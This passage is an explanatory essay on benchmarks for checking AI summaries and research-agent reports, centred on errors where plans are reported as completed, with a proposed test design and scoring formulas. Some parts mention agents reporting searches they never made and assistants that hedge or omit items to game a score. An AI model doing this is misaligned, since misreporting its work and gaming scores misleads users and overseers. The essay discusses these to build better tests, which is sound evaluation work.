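The process has five stages. First, a language model summarises a news story or Wikipedia article of 300 to 1,000 words. Second, another model finds the sentences in the article that support each sentence of the summary, three models vote on whether the support is enough, and a model rewrites any sentence that fails. Third, a model receives one of the recipes, chooses where to apply it and explains the change. Fourth, it writes the faulty summary. Fifth, the program assembles an answer key with the wrong sentence, the evidence, the type of error, the explanation and a correction. In one example, the model changed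 "should still reach" to "reached" in a sentence about a hoped-for $9 billion in box-office takings for 2023.

The test set has 519 items. Of these, 252 contain no error and 85 contain a predicate error, meaning the summary misstates what happened or what somebody did. The table shows results for models that received no worked example and for a small model the researchers trained on similar planted errors.

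| Model | Predicate errors correctly identified | Error-free summaries accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 63.5% | 41.3% |
| o3 | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 75.8% |
| InFi-Checker (trained Llama 3.1 8B) | 95.3% | 89.3% |

The predicate class includes both predictions presented as facts and swapped relations, such as changing an "impact" on cinemas that is "emerging" to an "absence" that is "receding". Neither the main results nor the appendix gives separate figures for the two, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 overlooked more than a third of the predictions presented as facts.

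A model also gets no credit for noticing an error if it names the wrong type. The appendix shows the effect for three models, tested with one worked example. GPT-4o named 72 of the 85 predicate errors correctly and accepted only three of the faulty summaries as error-free. It gave the other ten a different label, such as an error of circumstance, which covers times and places and is a reasonable label for a future event moved into the past. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted five faulty summaries and o3 accepted one. There is no such breakdown for GPT-5, but it accepted fewer than half of the correct summaries, so its low score probably doesn't come from accepting summaries too readily.

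GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to filter the test set, keeping only items whose labels it judged correct, and then tested it on the remaining items. The filter seems to have worked, since people who checked 140 of the items found problems in only two.

The trained checkers did less well on real errors, which were taken from FRANK, a collection of mistakes made by summarisation systems. Training on planted errors raised Qwen3 8B's score on planted errors from 76.5% to 93.5%, but lowered its score on FRANK's predicate errors from 58.8% to 42.2%. The trained Llama model scored 28.1% on the same FRANK errors. FRANK summaries often contain several errors while a model usually names one, which lowers every score but doesn't explain why training made Qwen3 worse. A checker that catches a planted "grew" in place of "forecast growth" may therefore miss the same error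 when an assistant makes it.

The prediction recipe also never presents a completed event as still planned, so the benchmark can't measure this kind of understatement. Because the article is the only reference, a checker can get full marks without verifying that the article is current.

### Checking claims in policy and research reports

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark closer to a policy researcher's work, created at RAND, an American research organisation. Models judge whether claims are faithful to published policy reports, using six categories of truthfulness instead of "true" and "false". The categories are meant to show how models handle unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions.

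In preliminary tests, the systems were right 48% to 54% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing among six equally common categories. These figures don't measure how often the systems overstate the status of a plan, but having more than two categories would help measure that. The claim "the ministry has opened 40 clinics" is partly inaccurate if 12 of 40 promised clinics are open and simply false if none are, but a true-or-false test would give both cases the same label.

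Abdurahaman and colleagues also tried to generate claims automatically, but the systems struggled to write complex ones and people had to correct much of the output. Anyone producing hundreds of test items about project status should expect to make similar corrections. The researchers' advice to add claims that span several documents is especially relevant here, since one document usually announces a clinic and another reports its opening.

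Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, studied how well people and models check the output of research agents. They recruited doctoral students who had published in the relevant field. Agents wrote reports on questions the students had proposed. Among the claims to check, the researchers hid 143 whose answers they knew, including 120 with a planted error.

Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%, so most of the experts' errors must have been false claims that they accepted. They then reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of three AI checkers, one after another, and changed their answers when a checker had better evidence. After three rounds, their accuracy was 90.9%.

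The finished benchmark has 944 claims from 20 reports. The team's checker, which searches the web and reads whole documents, was 83.4% accurate on the test portion when it ran on GPT-4.1. The team compared it with four checkers that were designed for simpler claims and judge mainly from short passages, the best of which reached 58.5%. The comparison may favour the team's checker, because the experts had revised their labels after reading explanations from two versions of it. The team's checker cost $1.16 per claim, so checking 200 claims about the status of projects would cost about $230.

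One of the agents' mistakes looks like overstated status. A report said that the PILLAR trial of an injectable HIV-prevention drug had found in 2024 that 75% of American participants preferred it to daily pills. The expert marked this as contradicted, partly because the trial was still running and was estimated to finish in December 2025. That reason isn't conclusive, because a trial can publish interim results and an estimated completion date is only a plan. The stronger evidence was that the cited press release didn't mention the trial or the 75% figure.

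However, DeepFact can't measure errors in both directions. Its rules exclude statements about the future, such as "We will extend this method to multilingual data next year", because they can't be verified. A checker following these rules would examine "the ministry has opened 40 clinics" but could skip "the ministry will open 40 clinics", even if the clinics had been open for months. DeepFact's list of 22 error types includes out-of-date sources and dropped qualifiers, but not plans presented as outcomes.

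### When the judge trusts an incomplete record

A judge that can look up whether something is still current may rely too much on the record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes these as numbered documents, and its official index shows which have replaced which. For 48 replacements, the researchers wrote answers to questions such as which document specified a given protocol on a given date.

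| Answer cites | Date of the question | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The old document | After its replacement | No |
| The new document | After the replacement | Yes |
| The old document | Before the replacement existed | Yes |
| An older document that a newer one amended but didn't replace | After the amendment | Yes |

With a correct record of the cited document's status, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup would have done the same, so this result is weak evidence of the judges' ability. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The judges could still see the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations they caught.

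| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Most of the missed citations passed without comment. The record's false statement was only part of the problem. When the researchers changed "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini still caught only 6 and GPT-5.5 only 10. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. Of the 48 documents that had only been amended, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 when it had no record, none when it had the incomplete record, and 8 when the warning was added.

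The same thing could happen with a list of building projects. If nobody has updated the entry for a clinic that opened in June, a judge that relies on the list may accept "the clinic is still planned" even when it is also given a news story about the opening. Shah and colleagues tested only replaced documents, so this is an inference, but it is a good reason not to use such a list as the only answer key.

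Their pilot also shows why a test needs correct answers that resemble the wrong ones. Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as the best judges. But it also rejected 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents at a date when they were still current. It was rejecting old documents whether or not they were out of date, so it would have scored highly on a test made up only of outdated citations.

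### Building a test for research agents

A test of status errors can borrow from all of these benchmarks. The design below is a proposal that nobody has yet run.

The first step is to collect items at every stage from "proposed" to "achieved its aim", in several fields, such as laws, clinics and power plants. Some projects should have missed their target dates and others should have finished early, because otherwise an assistant could score well by comparing each target date with today's date. Datasets of corporate promises could supply some of the plans, though most of their labels don't show whether the company kept its promise. Cancelled projects need their own group, because calling a cancelled clinic "planned" is a different mistake from calling a planned clinic "open".

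For each item, the testers record what the main source says and what is true on the date of the question, with evidence for both. An example with four invented clinics shows why both records are necessary.

| Clinic | Main source | Status on 5 December 2026 | Mistake it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashby | March 2025: "will open in June 2026" | Open since June | Repeating an old plan |
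| Birch Hill | March 2025: "will open in June 2026" | Under construction | Assuming that a passed date was met |
| Corfield | May 2026: "has opened" | Open | Hedging a clear fact |
| Denham | March 2025: "will open in 2028" | Planned | Reporting a plan as done |

To keep the test fair, the pages available to the assistant must include evidence that Ashby has opened. The testers should save a copy of all the pages, as Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend for legal benchmarks, because the right answer can change with the date. They should leave a clinic out of the main score if nobody can establish whether it is open.

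Each plan then needs a matching completed item of the same kind, with a similar size, location, age and amount of press coverage. Otherwise an assistant might do well by learning that village clinics usually open and nuclear reactors usually run late. The closest match is the same clinic at two dates, with pages saved up to April for one version and up to July for the other. Matching is easy to get wrong. Shah and colleagues matched their replaced and amended documents on dates and titles, but found after the runs that a replacement's summary usually repeats much of its predecessor's, while an amendment's does not. The judges may have used this resemblance as a clue.

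Testers should next have the agent write a report on a subject such as rural health, without asking it directly about each clinic. A report could cover ten items, mixing plans and completed projects so that the request doesn't give away which are which. The testers should repeat each report several times and keep the search logs and notes, which can show where "will open" became "has opened". Asking directly about the same items in a separate run would show whether the agent misunderstood the source or made the mistake while writing.

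Annotators then read each report without seeing the answer key and label the stage it gives for each item. They need the surrounding text because a later paragraph may correct an earlier one. They also have to catch claims that are implied rather than stated. For example, "The 40 new clinics will need more nurses" implies that the clinics exist, or at least soon will. If the report says that the clinics "may have opened", the right label is "unclear", and the testers should decide how to score it before they see any results. An assistant that received credit for every "unclear" could get full marks by hedging on every item.

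A test needs separate labels for whether a project is running and whether it achieved its aim. The Stockholm Environment Institute makes a similar division in a scheme for classifying policy evaluations. The scheme puts implementation among the variables for how a policy worked, and effectiveness and impact among those for what it achieved.

Finally, the testers compare each label with both the source and the true status. A report that Birch Hill has opened goes beyond its source and is false. A report that Ashby will open in June 2026 matches its source but is out of date. The testers should count overstated and understated cases separately. They should also count omitted items, since an assistant can avoid mistakes by leaving items out.

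### Scoring two assistants

Suppose the test has 120 plans and 80 completed items. Forty of the completed items match one plan each, and the other 40 match two. The simplest score treats every item as either finished or unfinished:

overstatement rate = plans reported as done ÷ all plans

understatement rate = completed items reported as planned ÷ all completed items

balanced accuracy = 1 − (overstatement rate + understatement rate) ÷ 2

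Assistant A reports 30 of the plans as done and 4 of the completed items as planned. Assistant B hedges whenever it can, so it never reports a plan as done, but it describes 48 of the completed items as planned.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstatement rate | 30 ÷ 120 = 25% | 0 ÷ 120 = 0% |
| Understatement rate | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 48 ÷ 80 = 60% |
| Items correct | 166 of 200 (0.83) | 152 of 200 (0.76) |
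| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.70 |

A test that counted only plans reported as done would give B a perfect score. But B's reports would be of little use to a patient, because they would list 48 working clinics as still planned. An assistant that called every item planned would do even worse, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

The share of items correct is a poor substitute for balanced accuracy because it depends on the mix of plans and completed items. If the test had 180 plans and 20 completed items, and both assistants made errors on each type at the same rates as before, A would get 77% of the items right and B 94%, which would reverse their ranking. Their balanced accuracy would still be 0.85 for A and 0.70 for B.

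A reader of A's report would also want to know how far to trust the word "opened". Of the 106 items A describes as done, 30 (28%) are not. That percentage depends on the mix of projects, so it applies only to reports about a similar set.

With 120 plans, the margin of error on A's 25% is about eight percentage points either way. It could be wider in practice, because one bad note can cause errors in several items in the same report. To account for this in DeepFact, Huang and colleagues resampled whole reports instead of single claims when they estimated the uncertainty of their results.

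The two rates also don't count mistakes between neighbouring stages, such as calling a proposed law adopted when it isn't yet in force either way. Testers can show these mistakes in a grid with the true stage in the rows and the reported stage in the columns. If a developer tries to fix A by telling the assistant to be careful about plans, testers need to measure both rates again, because similar prompts made some small models reject valid inferences.

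### Which mistakes are worse

Balanced accuracy treats a 10-point rise in either error rate as equally bad, but users may disagree. A patient who travels to an unbuilt clinic loses a day, while one who doesn't know that a clinic has opened may go without treatment. For legal answers, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose weighting claims by the risk to the user. They would also give a system no credit for how it responds if it states an unsupported deadline as settled law in a high-risk case.

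A weighted version of the score could be:

weighted score = 1 − (w × overstatement rate + understatement rate) ÷ (w + 1)

Here w is how many times worse it is to overstate than to understate. At w = 1, the score is the balanced accuracy. At w = 3, B moves ahead of A, 0.85 to 0.80. The two are level at w = 2.2. Anyone who publishes a weighted score should therefore choose the weight before seeing the results and print the raw counts beside the score. One weight may not suit every item. Telling a company that a proposed ban is already law could make it withdraw a product, whereas calling an announced museum "scheduled" would rarely harm anyone.

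### Disagreement between annotators

Annotators will disagree about some items because the status is open to interpretation, as it was for the delay to the EU's AI Act on 30 June 2026. Testers should report disagreement about whether a clinic is open separately from disagreement about whether it is "scheduled" or "under construction", because only the first affects the finished-or-unfinished score.

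Annotators can agree and still be wrong. The DeepFact experts missed many planted errors despite their specialist knowledge, which is a good reason to hide some items with known answers among the rest. Showing annotators an AI checker's reasoning could help, but they should record their own answer first. On the hidden claims, a correct checker led experts to fix their own mistake in 22.4% of cases, and a wrong checker led them to abandon a correct answer in 2.8%. A checker that regularly mistook plans for results could do more harm than this.

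### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Labelling thousands of sentences by hand is slow, so most testers will want a model to do it. A model that compares only how certain two texts sound could miss a plan reported as done, so it should have to name the stage given in the report, such as planned or completed, and quote the words that show it.

Asking only whether an answer is wrong can produce misleading results. In the test with internet standards, Claude, Gemini and Gemma objected to about 40% of the answers that cited the current document, but never because the document was out of date. If the researchers had counted every objection, these judges would have appeared to make far more mistakes about whether a document was current than they did.

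Even a good judge can distort a low error rate. Suppose it catches 90% of the plans that an assistant reports as done, but also flags 5% of the plans that the assistant describes correctly. For Assistant A, it would flag on average 27 of the 30 real errors and 4.5 of the other 90 plans, a total of 31.5. That is close to the true number because the 3 errors it misses nearly offset the 4.5 plans it wrongly flags. For Assistant B, which made no such errors, it would still flag about six plans.

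If people label a random sample of the same items, the testers can estimate how often the judge makes each mistake and correct the result:

corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For A, this gives (0.2625 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.25, the true rate. For B, it gives (0.05 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0. The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at about the same rates for both assistants, which might not be true if, for instance, one of them writes long sentences full of qualifications. Taranukhin and Shwartz also advise having experts confirm a model's labels for high-risk claims, because automated judges can make the same errors as the systems they assess.

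### Answers that leak into training

Once researchers publish the test, later models may train on its answers, and a research agent may find the answer key while searching the web. Any benchmark has these problems, but a test about status has another, because the plans it describes may be carried out before a later model is trained. Suppose the Denham clinic opens in 2028 and someone then tests a model trained after the opening. The question is still dated 5 December 2026, but the model may answer from memory that Denham is open, and the test will count this as reporting a plan as done. The model's mistake is about the date, which is not the kind of mistake the test was designed to find.

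A newer model's training data may also include news that projects such as Ashby have opened. The model's understatement rate would then fall even if it had become no better at reading sources. The testers can check for this by comparing items whose status changed before the model's training cutoff with items whose status changed afterwards.

The best protection is to keep some items private and add new ones every few months. Testers could also write pages about invented clinics, which no model can have memorized, and add them to the saved collection. Invented pages tend to be tidier than real ones, though, and the results from FRANK show the risk of relying on artificial errors alone. Because the contents change, testers should report the test version with every published score, as Huang and colleagues require for DeepFact.

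### What the assistant should write

An assistant that passes this test still can't know about an opening that no page has reported, but it can tell the reader each project's status, the date of the evidence, and whether it looked for later confirmation.

| Clinic | Status | Date of evidence | Later confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashby | Open | Ministry notice, 3 June 2026 | Searched on 5 December 2026; a local paper described patients there in October |
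| Birch Hill | Was due to open in June 2026 | Ministry announcement, March 2025 | Searched on 5 December 2026; found no report of an opening |
| Denham | Due to open in 2028 | Ministry announcement, March 2025 | Not sought |

The last column shows whether the agent searched and found nothing or didn't search. Without it, a reader might take "No confirmation found" as evidence that Birch Hill is still closed when nobody had checked. Agents sometimes report searches they never made, so a program should fill in the search date from the agent's log, or at least check the agent's entry against the log.

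Nobody has tested whether this format reduces errors or helps readers, and the best evidence for it is indirect. Larger models switched from old advice to new much more reliably when they had the old advice's expiry date, and three of the four judges of internet standards did much better after a warning that their record was incomplete. The format also makes grading easier, because a checker can compare the status with the source, the date with the page and the search with the log.

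Dating a statement carefully doesn't excuse an assistant from reporting clear evidence. If a page in the search results says that Birch Hill opened last week, "found no report of an opening" is wrong.
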